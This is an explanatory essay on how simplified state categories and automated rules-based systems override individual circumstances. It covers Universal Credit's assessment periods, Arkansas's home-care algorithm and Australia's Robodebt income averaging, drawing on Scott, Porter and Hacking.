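# Enforced legibility: how automated welfare, tax and benefits decisions override local knowledge, and which oversight prevents it

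## How states simplify what they govern, and why officials trust numbers

Governments that pay benefits, assess taxes and recover debts sort people into categories, such as single or living with a partner, employed or out of work, and resident or absent. Officials never meet most of these people but apply the same categories to millions of files, and software now does much of the sorting. An automated decision is an official decision that software makes wholly or largely by itself, and it can determine whether a household gets its rent money or a demand for repayment. Sometimes the category does not fit the person, and the outcome then depends on whether anyone who knows the case can change the decision.

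The best-known theory of the problem comes from James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he set out to explain why states so often treat people who move around, such as nomads and herders, as enemies. He came to see attempts to settle them as part of a larger effort to arrange the population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and keep it from rebelling. He called what officials wanted "legibility", meaning the degree to which a state can read and compare people or things through its own standard records.

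The same Connecticut road is called the Guilford Road in Durham and the Durham Road in Guilford, because each town names it for where it leads. Both names work well for residents. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears only "the Durham Road" from an injured driver cannot tell where to send help. The state's name, Route 77, identifies only one road. Scott gives this example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), a short restatement of his book. He also grants there that officials need legibility to deliver benefits to disabled people just as they need it to watch political enemies.

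### Forests, land and surnames

In the late eighteenth century, treasury officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue a forest could yield year after year. Foresters had been dividing each forest into equal plots and cutting one a year, but the plots did not hold equal amounts of timber. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a more exact method. His assistants walked abreast through a sample plot carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. Each man started with a known number of nails, so counting the leftovers gave the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. With tables of these volumes, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of a whole forest from his office.

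The tables covered only commercial wood. Peasants had used the same trees for fodder, thatch, fruit, bedding, fencing and medicine, and had grazed animals and made charcoal among them. Foresters then made real forests resemble the tables by clearing the underbrush and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows of trees the same age. This hurt peasants immediately. The treasury did very well for a long time, because a crop of trees may take eighty years to mature and growth faltered only with the second planting. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently benefited from soil that the old mixed forest had built up. German foresters later put up nesting boxes for the missing birds and reintroduced ant colonies, which schoolchildren tended.

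This history shows how long a failure can stay hidden when it damages things that nobody is counting. Scott offers it as a parable, so it is not evidence of how often simplification fails.

Land posed a different problem for tax officials, who needed a person to bill for every field. Scott describes an imaginary village, based on Southeast Asian practice, where families hold plots only for the main growing season and the village redistributes the land every seven years. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals on it. When a storm fells a tree, the family that planted it gets the trunk, the immediate neighbours get the branches, and any poorer villager may take the leaves and twigs. These rules are clear to the villagers, but no clerk could record them in a register that links each parcel to one owner.

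The cadastral map, a scale survey of all landholdings, came with a register that had no place for shared or seasonal rights, or for the straw, rabbits and mushrooms that a wheat field also supplied. Governments usually imposed individual freehold ownership, which fitted the register, instead of adapting the register to village practice. In India the colonial land settlement made the people who paid the land tax full owners, and millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost customary rights. In the Mekong Delta, Vietnamese clerks who understood the French paperwork sometimes became landlords of whole villages whose farmers had believed they were opening up free common land.

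Scott acknowledges that custom was not always kinder. In the village he describes, childless women who married in get no food during a severe famine and must return to their birthplaces. Registration did not always change how people farmed, either. Some Russian peasants registered a consolidated farm but went on ploughing their old scattered strips.

A tax roll is also useless if the clerk cannot tell one John from another. Scott asks the reader to imagine a tax collector in medieval England, where six Christian names covered 90 percent of the men. Neighbours told men apart by descriptions such as "the miller" or "the short one", which changed when the man did. A permanent, inherited surname gave the clerk a fixed label but no longer described its holder, since a miller's descendants stayed Miller whatever their trade. Second names spread with the reach of the tax office. When Florence attempted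 a census of people and wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. Tuscans guessed what the census was for, and their resistance helped to defeat it.

Colonial governments could be more abrupt. On 21 November 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered Filipinos to take surnames from an official catalogue. Officials gave each town a few pages of the alphabetical list, and in some regions whole towns still have surnames that begin with the same letter. Clavería also forbade priests and officials to accept any petition, deed or application that did not use the new names, and he declared such papers void, even if the claims in them were honest. The registers rarely recorded people's previous names, so officials could no longer trace property and tax payments back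 beyond the change.

### When simplification becomes dangerous

Scott regarded maps and registers as ordinary tools of government that give planners the capacity to remake a society. He thought a full-scale disaster needed three other things. The first is high modernism, his name for overconfidence that society can be redesigned from above on scientific principles, which makes planners want to remake it. The second is an authoritarian state that will use force to carry out the design. The third is a society too weak to resist, usually after war, revolution or colonial conquest. His examples include Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, though critics complain that he chose cases that fit his argument.

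A benefits agency in a democracy keeps standard records, and its managers may be overconfident about them, but it also faces courts, elections and newspapers. Scott's theory therefore gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from welfare software, and he adds that even high-modernist plans could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. But benefit claimants are often badly placed to negotiate. Someone who needs this week's payment to buy food cannot easily wait for a hearing. This point extends Scott's argument and has to be tested against the record of particular systems.

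His account of why plans fail applies more directly. He argues that any formal scheme depends on informal skill that the scheme does not contain, which is why workers can nearly halt production by following every rule to the letter. He uses the Greek word métis for knowledge that comes only from practice. His clearest example is the harbour pilot. A captain who has crossed an ocean by the general rules of navigation hands the ship to a local pilot at the port, because the pilot knows its currents, shifting sandbars and traffic. Most of what the pilot knows would be useless in another harbour.

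Scott also contrasts a shipping insurer, which can work from the probability of accidents across a whole fleet, with a sailor, who cares about the current voyage. Similarly, a 2 percent error rate may be a good result for a benefits agency, but it is no comfort to a claimant whose case the agency gets wrong.

In welfare and tax, local knowledge is what claimants, caseworkers and communities know about a particular case, and métis is its practical form, learned through experience. A caseworker may have learned from experience that a certain employer always issues payslips late, while a claimant simply knows the date her partner left. Either can be wrong or lying, and a caseworker who knows a town well may share its prejudices. Scott admits that practical knowledge is often bound up with domination and exclusion. He argues that formal schemes cannot do without it, but he does not claim that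 it should always prevail.

### Why officials prefer a number

Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that when outsiders do not trust officials' judgement, officials give it up for strict quantification. In a summary of the book, he describes quantitative objectivity as the use of rules "to confine and tame the personal and subjective". On this view, numbers give officials some protection from criticism, because they can say that the method produced the answer and that anyone else would have got the same one.

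In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) traces the history of cost-benefit analysis through the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they did not examine its calculations closely. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorise construction. The Corps's opponents could now challenge that finding. Electric utilities objected to public power stations and railways objected to public canals, and both sent representatives to the hearings to ask how the Corps had forecast freight traffic or chosen its interest rates.

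The worst trouble came from inside the government, when the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. They measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform rules seemed like the only way to avoid another such fight. In adopting them, the agencies gave up discretion, an official's legal power to choose an outcome based on the particular case.

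American accountants also lost much of their discretion to standard rules in the 1920s and 1930s. Leaders of the profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public would do better to rely on an accountant's opinion. But regulators feared that investors would stop believing accounts that lacked standard categories. Porter concludes, contrary to the usual complaint about rule by experts, that a profession that may only calculate is weak if an elite is defined by its discretion over public matters.

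Porter's remarks on income tax come closest to welfare. He allows that expert officials who told each citizen what to pay might do a better job than the rules. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Fixed rules protect citizens and officials from each other. Anyone who proposes to give judgement back to caseworkers has to answer this point, because a caseworker who bends a rule for one family invites the charge of favouritism from the next.

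Standard measures also move power away from the people nearest the case. Porter gives the example of mental tests in schools, which gave administrators more power and teachers less. But his cases are mostly American, and the distrust in them came from rich companies, rival agencies and investors. Claimants seldom have that much power, so when numbers protect a welfare official from critics, those critics are more likely to be auditors and politicians.

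### How categories become real

Porter's argument does not explain where the categories come from. Alain Desrosières, a statistician and historian at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, studied how INSEE and its predecessors created their categories. *The Economics of Convention and Statistics* (Desrosières, 2011) reports that French surveys since the eighteenth century grouped industries at first by raw material, then by production technique and finally by the use of the product. A glove-maker might therefore have been moved from leather to sewing to clothing while doing the same work.

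In the early 1950s, Jean Porte drew up a list of occupations for the French census. He put some jobs in a category because they met a stated criterion, and others because they resembled a typical member. Marxist and neoclassical economists both objected and asked for a single principle. Desrosières's colleagues were more interested in the coders, who often hesitated over where to put someone, though the published table doesn't record their doubts.

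A category of this sort is a convention that people agreed on before anyone could measure anything. It becomes real once people act on it. If employers and unions agree to divide jobs into grades, and firms pay by grade, a survey that sorts workers by the same grades will show that pay varies with grade. Desrosières cites work by Bénédicte Reynaud which showed that such surveys "rediscover" the scheme that organised the workplace. The finding is true, but it cannot show whether the grades were a sensible way to divide the work. Benefits data have the same limitation. If every file arrives already marked "couple" or "single", analysing those files will not reveal the households for which neither word is right.

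People also change once somebody has classified them. Assessors in France taxed doors and windows as a proxy for the size of a house. (A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for the fact the law depends on.) Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings, and Scott reports that the harm to rural health lasted for more than a century. The philosopher Ian Hacking was interested in cases where classification changes how people see themselves.

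*Making Up People* (Hacking, London Review of Books, 2006) gives the example of multiple personality. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, in patients who showed two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17 personalities per patient. Patients had learned what doctors expected, and doctors revised the diagnosis to match the patients. Hacking called this the looping effect, in which a classification may interact with the people it classifies (Hacking 2007). He claimed that in 1955 nobody lived and understood themselves as a "multiple", and that by 1985 many people did, but he left aside whether the disorder had existed all along.

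Government offices drive the same process. The London Review of Books essay mentions school systems that identify children with developmental problems and send them to special services. Hacking thinks well of these services, but he points out that their entry criteria also come to define what it is to be autistic. Lambert's *Hacking and Human Kinds* stresses how much of Hacking's work concerns classification by governments, and repeats his suggestion that nineteenth-century official tables of motives for suicide helped to create the suicide note. A milder version of this loop occurs when claimants learn to describe a fluctuating illness in the words of an assessment form. Even if they are entirely honest, the office will see a population that looks more like its form.

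### What makes legibility enforced

Scott observes that courts and government offices recognize virtually no facts except those in approved kinds of documents. An error in such a document can therefore carry more weight than an unrecorded truth, and for longer. Enforced legibility means holding a person to an official category even where it misdescribes their circumstances. It takes three separate acts: keeping a simplified record, making decisions based on it, and refusing to correct it.

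Suppose a woman's partner moved out in March, but the benefits office still records them as a couple. She needs some kind of entry to receive anything, and this one does her no harm until somebody acts on it. In April the office relies on it and stops her payment as a lone parent. This is an exclusion error, which means the office has refused or stopped support for someone who is entitled to it. The mistake is an ordinary one that a telephone call might correct, and enforcement begins when a call cannot correct it. She may bring in her former partner's new lease and find that the official who reads it has no power of override, so cannot replace the software's result with a different one. Or the office may insist on a signed statement from her former partner, who will not answer her messages.

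Refusal is a matter of degree. If the office corrects the entry after eight months, when she has already lost the flat, the correction is of little use to her. But an office that examines the lease and finds it forged has considered the correction and rightly rejected it on the facts. The term also does not cover a harsh rule that the office has applied accurately. A man of 64 who cannot draw a pension that starts at 65 may have a complaint against the law, but his file describes him correctly.

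Many records misdescribe people without much consequence. *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech* (Rinehart, 2024) cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 27 percent of Facebook users felt that the company's advertising categories misrepresented them. For most of them, the result was an irrelevant advertisement. The consequences were more serious when landlords could use similar tools to limit who saw their housing advertisements, and a fair-housing group sued. Clavería's surnames affected people more than either, because his officials kept a register, dealt with people by it, and had orders to reject any paper that contradicted it.

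### Rules, scores and language models

Much of the software in government offices learns nothing from data, though people often call all of it AI. Whether a system learns from data affects where its errors come from and who could find them.

A rules-based algorithm is software that follows steps people wrote in advance. For example, if a benefit pays up to 400 a month and falls by half of any earnings above 100, someone who earns 300 receives 400 − 0.5 × (300 − 100) = 300. The same inputs always give the same answer, and a person with access to the code can trace it line by line. If the program runs as intended but the answer is wrong, either a rule doesn't match the law or an input is factually wrong. Many offices also use fixed rules for data matching, comparing records held by different agencies to find links or discrepancies.

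A risk score is a number that a statistical model uses to rank people by their predicted likelihood of fraud or error. Analysts train the model on past cases whose outcomes investigators recorded, so that it can identify which recorded features tended to accompany fraud or error. Officials then choose a cut-off and investigate the cases above it. The score describes how people with similar records turned out, so it is limited evidence about any one person. Some people above the cut-off will be false positives, flagged although they have done nothing wrong. What happens to them depends on whether the office treats the flag as a reason to ask questions or as proof.

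A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read and write ordinary prose, including case files and letters. Even when a model reads a claimant's letter, the payment system still needs an amount, a start date and a household type, so what the model finds has to be entered in fields, and the claimant may need to have those entries corrected. Some people argue that AI will let governments do without simplification altogether, because a model can process a three-page account of a separation that would never fit on a form. However, the model can also produce a fluent summary that leaves out the date that decides the case.

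## Building categories, time periods and questions into software

Before offices automated routine decisions, the officials who met claimants had much of the power to decide how a general rule applied to a particular person. A law might require claimants to be available for work, but an official had to decide whether a man with a bad back and no car was available. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions, taken together, effectively become the policy.

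### From the caseworker to the designer

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this power in two areas of Dutch government as computers took over the work. In one of them, student grants, officials once knew most of their students, sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might decide that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

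Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Printing standard letters required standard types of decision, so officials had to assess cases in a uniform way, using the same kinds of information. By the early 1980s they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's result. After a 1986 law removed that step, clerks typed in the forms, the computer produced the decisions, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter the data themselves.

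Bovens and Zouridis call an agency at this last stage a system-level bureaucracy. Its staff build the system, manage it or deal with questions and complaints, and none of them decides routine cases. The people who design the system still have discretion, because they have to choose a definition for each vague term in the law. The student grant system, for example, applied an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. A misreading built into the system can affect every case, not just those handled by one caseworker.

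Automation did remove some of the old unfairness, since a student cannot be penalised for driving a car if the program has no field for cars. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in similar agencies which found that decisions were legally sounder when software supported the whole process. When it supported only part of the process, officials relied on it too heavily, and most of the errors occurred in these cases.

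But the same change kept officials from accepting valid excuses. Until 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Cameras and automatic fines then took over, and the law no longer allowed the reduction. Two cases cannot show that every office will change in the same way, and the argument applies only to large agencies that process routine cases under detailed rules. A law that requires officials to weigh competing interests is much harder to program.

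A system-level bureaucracy applies the law to a claimant in five steps. A statute sets out an entitlement in general terms. Officials turn it into a business rule, an instruction precise enough to program. The rule needs certain facts, so designers create a data field for each one and decide which answers the field will accept. The software then calculates a result from those answers. A claimant's circumstance can be left out at any of the middle steps, and a caseworker who sees only the result may not know which one.

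Zajko observes in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (2023) that fixed rules suit many kinds of eligibility check. The British and American systems described next are both rules-based algorithms.

### Universal Credit and the month with two paydays

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 requires a deduction for earned income but leaves the method to regulations. Ministers chose to divide each claim into monthly assessment periods, starting from the date of the claim, and to count the pay received in each one. They could have averaged earnings over a longer time, though that has problems of its own. Employers report every payment to the tax authority, which passes the data on. If no report arrives during a period, the software treats earnings from that job as zero, unless an official finds that somebody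 failed to report.

*Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), a Court of Appeal case, concerned four single mothers whom this method had harmed. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, claimed on 31 August 2017, the day before she started work. Her assessment periods therefore ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The school paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. When a month ended on a weekend, her wage arrived a day or two early and fell into a period that already contained the previous month's wage, so the next period had none.

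Uneven payments are hard on someone with rent due every month, and for claimants with children they also add up to less over time. These claimants may earn a set amount, the work allowance, before any deduction begins, but a period with two wages brings only one allowance, and the allowance for a period with no wage goes unused.

Suppose a woman earns £1,200 a month, has an allowance of £400 and could receive at most £1,200 in benefit. The office deducts 55 percent of her earnings above the allowance. If she receives one wage in each of two months, it deducts 0.55 × (1,200 − 400) = £440 each time, or £880 in total. If she receives both wages in the first month, it deducts 0.55 × (2,400 − 400) = £1,100 that month and nothing in the second, so she loses £220 on the same earnings.

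| | Award, first month | Award, second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage in each month | £760 | £760 | £1,520 |
| Two wages, then none | £100 | £1,200 | £1,300 |

The loss is 55 percent of the unused allowance, unless the larger deduction reduces the award to zero. In the real scheme the rate was 63 percent, and the women's allowance in 2018 was £192. A claimant with Johnson's dates had four periods without a wage that year, so she lost about £484. Johnson estimated her loss at about £500 a year and said she needed the money for her daughter's basic needs.

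The women tried to fix the problem themselves. Claire Woods closed her claim to open another with better dates, but the rules carried her old dates over to any new claim made within six months. Erin Barrett and Katie Stewart asked their employers to move their payday, and the employers refused. Officials could set aside an employer's report if it was late or wrong, but these reports were accurate, so the software still treated a steady wage as one that doubled and then fell to zero.

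In January 2012 the Minister for Welfare Reform wrote that people paid monthly should be able to line up their assessment period with their payday. That design might have prevented the problem, but officials dropped it after further work. The Court of Appeal found nothing in the papers to show that anyone had told the minister about wages arriving early. A decision about dates, made years before Johnson claimed, determined her income more than any judgement by the staff at her Jobcentre, who told her to complete the application that day.

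A lower court had ruled in 2019 that the department was misreading its own regulations and that they allowed an adjustment when a wage belonged to a different period. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lady Justice Rose reasoned that the drafters wanted a computer to calculate each award, without an official having to judge which work each payment was for. Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system. On the court's reading, the problem began with the regulations, which the drafters had written to suit a computer.

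The women won on another ground. Rose held that no reasonable minister would have refused to solve this problem. The department had argued that any large system needs firm rules, and that an exception would mean either rebuilding the calculator or having staff spend about 90 minutes on each correction. One official estimated that a rebuild would cost £7.35 million or more, and another estimated hundreds of millions. Rose answered that the department had already amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer", and that anyone with a calendar can predict when a payday will fall on a weekend.

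The department then changed the rules. A minister said she laid regulations on 20 October 2020 to let officials move a wage into a different period (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). In December an MP asked about compensation for past losses. The reply refers to reallocating earnings "in future" (StreetGuide, *Parliamentary Written Question*, 2020).

The judgment would be less help to someone with an unusual problem, because it relied on the fault being predictable and affecting very many people, possibly 85,000 claimants. Lord Justice Underhill added that a court should not call a system irrational merely because it produces very hard results in some individual cases.

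### Home care hours in Arkansas

A disabled person's need for care is less definite than the wage Universal Credit misplaced, which had an amount and a date. In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to calculate how much help a disabled person needs. The state's programme is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and pays attendants to help people wash, eat and get out of bed. Previously a nurse visited and decided the weekly hours. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy. Based on a nurse's assessment, the state paid his parents for 56 hours of care a week.

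Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued the state, describes the new method. The nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions. For tasks such as eating or using the toilet, she scored each person from 0 (managed alone) to 6 (totally dependent). Fixed rules, laid out like a flowchart, then used the answers to sort people into 23 tiers, called Resource Utilization Groups. The department had set the hours for each tier, and the nurse could no longer change them.

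Only about 60 of the items counted towards the tier. A nurse might learn that a man's wife had hurt her back and could no longer lift him, but this could not change his hours unless it changed one of those items. Scoring 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance") on a single item reduced some people's care by dozens of hours a month. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led Legal Aid's case, found that an assessor had recorded no foot problems for a client because the client's foot had been amputated.

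A May 2016 review by the department found that 47 percent of the people on the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. De Liban told Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. According to Legal Aid, the department also admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours for each tier. Nobody could therefore check how the department had turned a tier into hours, so even if the flowchart ranked people perfectly by need, it could still leave all of them with too little care.

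The software also contained mistakes. At a federal trial in 2016, Brant Fries, who had developed the method, used the answers of a claimant, Ethel Jacobs, to work out her category. His result differed from the state's, and the state agreed to restore her hours. The state's software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes problems. Fries later reported that the omission had hurt about 19 percent of the people on the programme, though he did not regard it as an error, and New York used the same version. The supplier did admit to miscoding cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

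Nobody at the department was able to notice. Its director for the programme testified that he did not understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it. When a nurse gave someone too few hours, people could at least ask her why.

The state argued that nurses' judgement invited favouritism and that an objective tool would treat people alike, although claimants replied that the state had produced no evidence of bias. Some people did gain hours under the tool. Fries had advised the state to phase in the change and let staff adjust some results, and he was scathing when it did neither. The federal government, which paid most of the bill, wanted even less discretion. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal official who wrote in June 2018 that her agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".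 Porter found the same distrust among the overseers of American engineers and accountants.

### What the Ledgerwood court decided

Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court in January 2017. They alleged an average cut of 43 percent in their hours, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Another summary, Midpage (2017), lists going without food and staying in soiled clothes among the consequences. The judge temporarily barred the department from reassessing the claimants and cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November. The court found that money could not repair this kind of harm and that the claimants did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing.

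The court also found that the plaintiffs would probably win their main argument, which was about procedure. The department had announced its new rules without telling the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* reports that in May 2018 the trial judge barred the department from using the method for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Neither court decided whether the algorithm measured need correctly, so the state could still adopt the same algorithm again after publishing a better notice.

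In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban attributes the system's removal to the lawsuits, publicity, workshops and pressure from legislators, who told the state to get rid of it. He reports that its replacement, which also used algorithms, found 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. The state had kept the power to set the eligibility threshold after the litigation removed the first system.

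The thresholds vary a good deal. In *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil found that every American state uses automated tools to decide who qualifies for home care, and that a person who qualifies in New Jersey might not in Washington, DC. They conclude that no such tool can be good and call for universal home care. The variation shows that each state makes a political choice about whom to help, but a standard test could still treat similar people in the same state alike.

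Tools of this kind are still spreading. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports cuts for nearly 900 people in Nebraska and plans for Ohio and Indiana. Its headline uses the word AI, though the Arkansas version was a flowchart about 20 printed pages long.

### Making people fit the form

Local staff who record people's lives as data keep some discretion. An Arkansas nurse, for example, still chose between a 3 and a 4, although she could not choose the hours. In *Making the eyes of the state*, Cerna-Aragon and García (2025) studied local officials in Peruvian municipalities who collect the information that an algorithm uses to classify people for welfare. The system's rules and technology constrained these officials, who bent the rules and found workarounds to make the classification work in local conditions.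 Cerna-Aragon and García describe them as balancing inadequate rules against scarce resources and the demands of local people.

Because officials can work around the software's categories, people near the case keep some influence even in a system-level bureaucracy. But a workaround is a poor substitute for a legal power to correct the result. Whether a family gets one depends on which official they meet, people with connections may be favoured, and the designers may never learn that their categories failed. Interviews and observation can show that officials use workarounds, but not how often these make the classification more accurate.

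Claimants do similar work. Legal Aid of Arkansas advises people to keep a dated record of falls, collect recent medical papers and ask the nurse what the possible scores are. This is honest, but it takes effort from people who may need help to hold a pen. *Turning noise into signal* (Kuseyri, 2026) describes Indra, a woman in Rotterdam who qualified for a local tax waiver. Her bank balance looked unusually high because her rent was due the following week. She feared that the municipality would misread the larger figure, so she waited until she had paid the rent to apply.

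Other claimants considered paydays when choosing work. Katie Stewart began asking employers about their payday before she applied for a job. Claire Woods wanted to become an occupational therapist and needed experience in the health service, which paid on the last working day of the month. She instead took secretarial work at a livestock auction, where the employer agreed to pay her in the first week. After that, her benefit record alone would have shown regular wages and no sign of a problem.

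Sometimes the system accepts only a false answer. Kuseyri also met Amir, who had lost his job after emergency surgery. To claim as part of a couple, he had to give his wife's citizen service number, but she was still waiting for an immigration decision and did not have one. The authorities advised him to apply as a single parent and add her later. He worried that leaving her out might count as fraud.

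## Replacing the legal fact with an easier measurement

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit claimants using a record of each person's total earnings in a tax year. Unlike the records at Danielle Johnson's benefit office, it did not show the date of each wage. The government used the annual total as a proxy for earnings in each fortnight, much as French assessors once used doors and windows as a proxy for the size of a house. A proxy is convenient when somebody has already collected it in the same form for everyone. Because it matches the fact the law depends on for many people, officials can easily forget that the two are different.

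### A year's earnings spread over 26 fortnights

Australian law sets working-age benefits according to what the claimant earned or received in each fortnight. Someone who earned well until Christmas and then lost her job can therefore get a full payment in January, when she has no other income. Claimants report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and some report too little. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the government wanted to recover the resulting overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

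The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, built the scheme known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked. The tax office supplied each person's income. The software spread that income evenly over a set period to get an assumed figure for each fortnight, then compared it with what the person had reported at the time. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, Centrelink wrote to the person about the difference and asked them to confirm or update their income details.

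When people did not reply, or did not send enough to explain the difference, the department decided that they owed a debt and calculated it from the assumed figures. Claimants then had to prove that they owed nothing. The department collected the money by reducing later benefit payments, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, without warning.

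The software was a rules-based algorithm, and its crucial step was a division.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Under simplified rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight (the "free area"). Her tax record shows 13 × A$1,600 = A$20,800 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$800 every fortnight.

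On that assumption, each benefit payment was too high by 0.5 × (800 − 150) = A$325, and her debt for 13 payments is 13 × A$325 = A$4,225. In fact she owes nothing. The tax office's total and her own reports are both correct, and the whole debt comes from assuming that she earned the money at an even rate.

The debts the government actually claimed were about the same size. The Federal Court found that it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

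### When averaging gives the right answer

Averaging is exact for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also give the right total for someone whose earnings vary within limits. The table applies the same simplified rules to four people who each earned A$20,800 in the year and reported their earnings correctly. It assumes a maximum benefit of A$600 a fortnight.

| Earnings | Time on benefit | Correct deduction | Deduction after averaging | False debt |
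|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$800 every fortnight | All year | A$8,450 | A$8,450 | None |
| A$1,000 and A$600 in turn | All year | A$8,450 | A$8,450 | None |
| A$1,600 and nothing in turn | All year | A$7,800 | A$8,450 | A$650 |
| A$1,600 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | Second half | None | A$4,225 | A$4,225 |

The second person loses more benefit in a fortnight with high earnings and less in one with low earnings, and the differences cancel out. The third person's wage of A$1,600 is more than enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit to zero, but averaging moves some of the wage into the next fortnight, where it reduces that benefit too. Averaging harms the fourth person most because she earned all her money before she claimed any benefit.

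Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone on benefit all year who earns A$300 every second fortnight and nothing in between should lose A$75 in each working fortnight. Their average is A$150 a fortnight, which equals the free area, so the software would deduct nothing. If they had hidden the earnings, averaging would have missed the overpayment.

The method's accuracy therefore depended on how many claimants had steady earnings, or at least claimed all year. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, studied this for the public inquiry into the scheme. He points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who works full-time in the summer and studies from March closely resembles the fourth person in the table. He also found that averaging contradicted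 social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, his analysis of the government's own data showed that very few recipients had stable incomes. He first warned about the problem in 2017, when he thought officials "can't possibly have done that". If the department had looked at the same data before it started, it could have seen that its proxy fitted people who worked all year much better than people who claimed benefits.

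### What officials knew about the law

The department had reason to doubt the method before the scheme began. It first suggested the idea in late 2014 to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. That department's lawyers replied that averaging might be inconsistent with the statute, which required actual fortnightly income. Its policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, established this in passages that the Federal Court later quoted.

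In February 2015 officials put the plan to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, and advised him in writing that the law would have to change. Morrison signed their document on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary legislation. By 3 March they had a proposal ready for Cabinet which said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, notes that the Department of Social Services had raised its concerns throughout January and February.

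The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Parliament could have made annual income the legal test. Some claimants would have lost money, but people could have debated the change first. Officials left averaging out of the proposal, so the test changed in practice without that debate.

Justice Beach, who wrote the 2026 judgment, found that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if not in March 2015. The government kept the scheme going for more than two years after that, even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. In November 2019, the same month a class action began, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the department's use of averaging was neither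 accurate nor lawful.

### Compensation and findings about individuals

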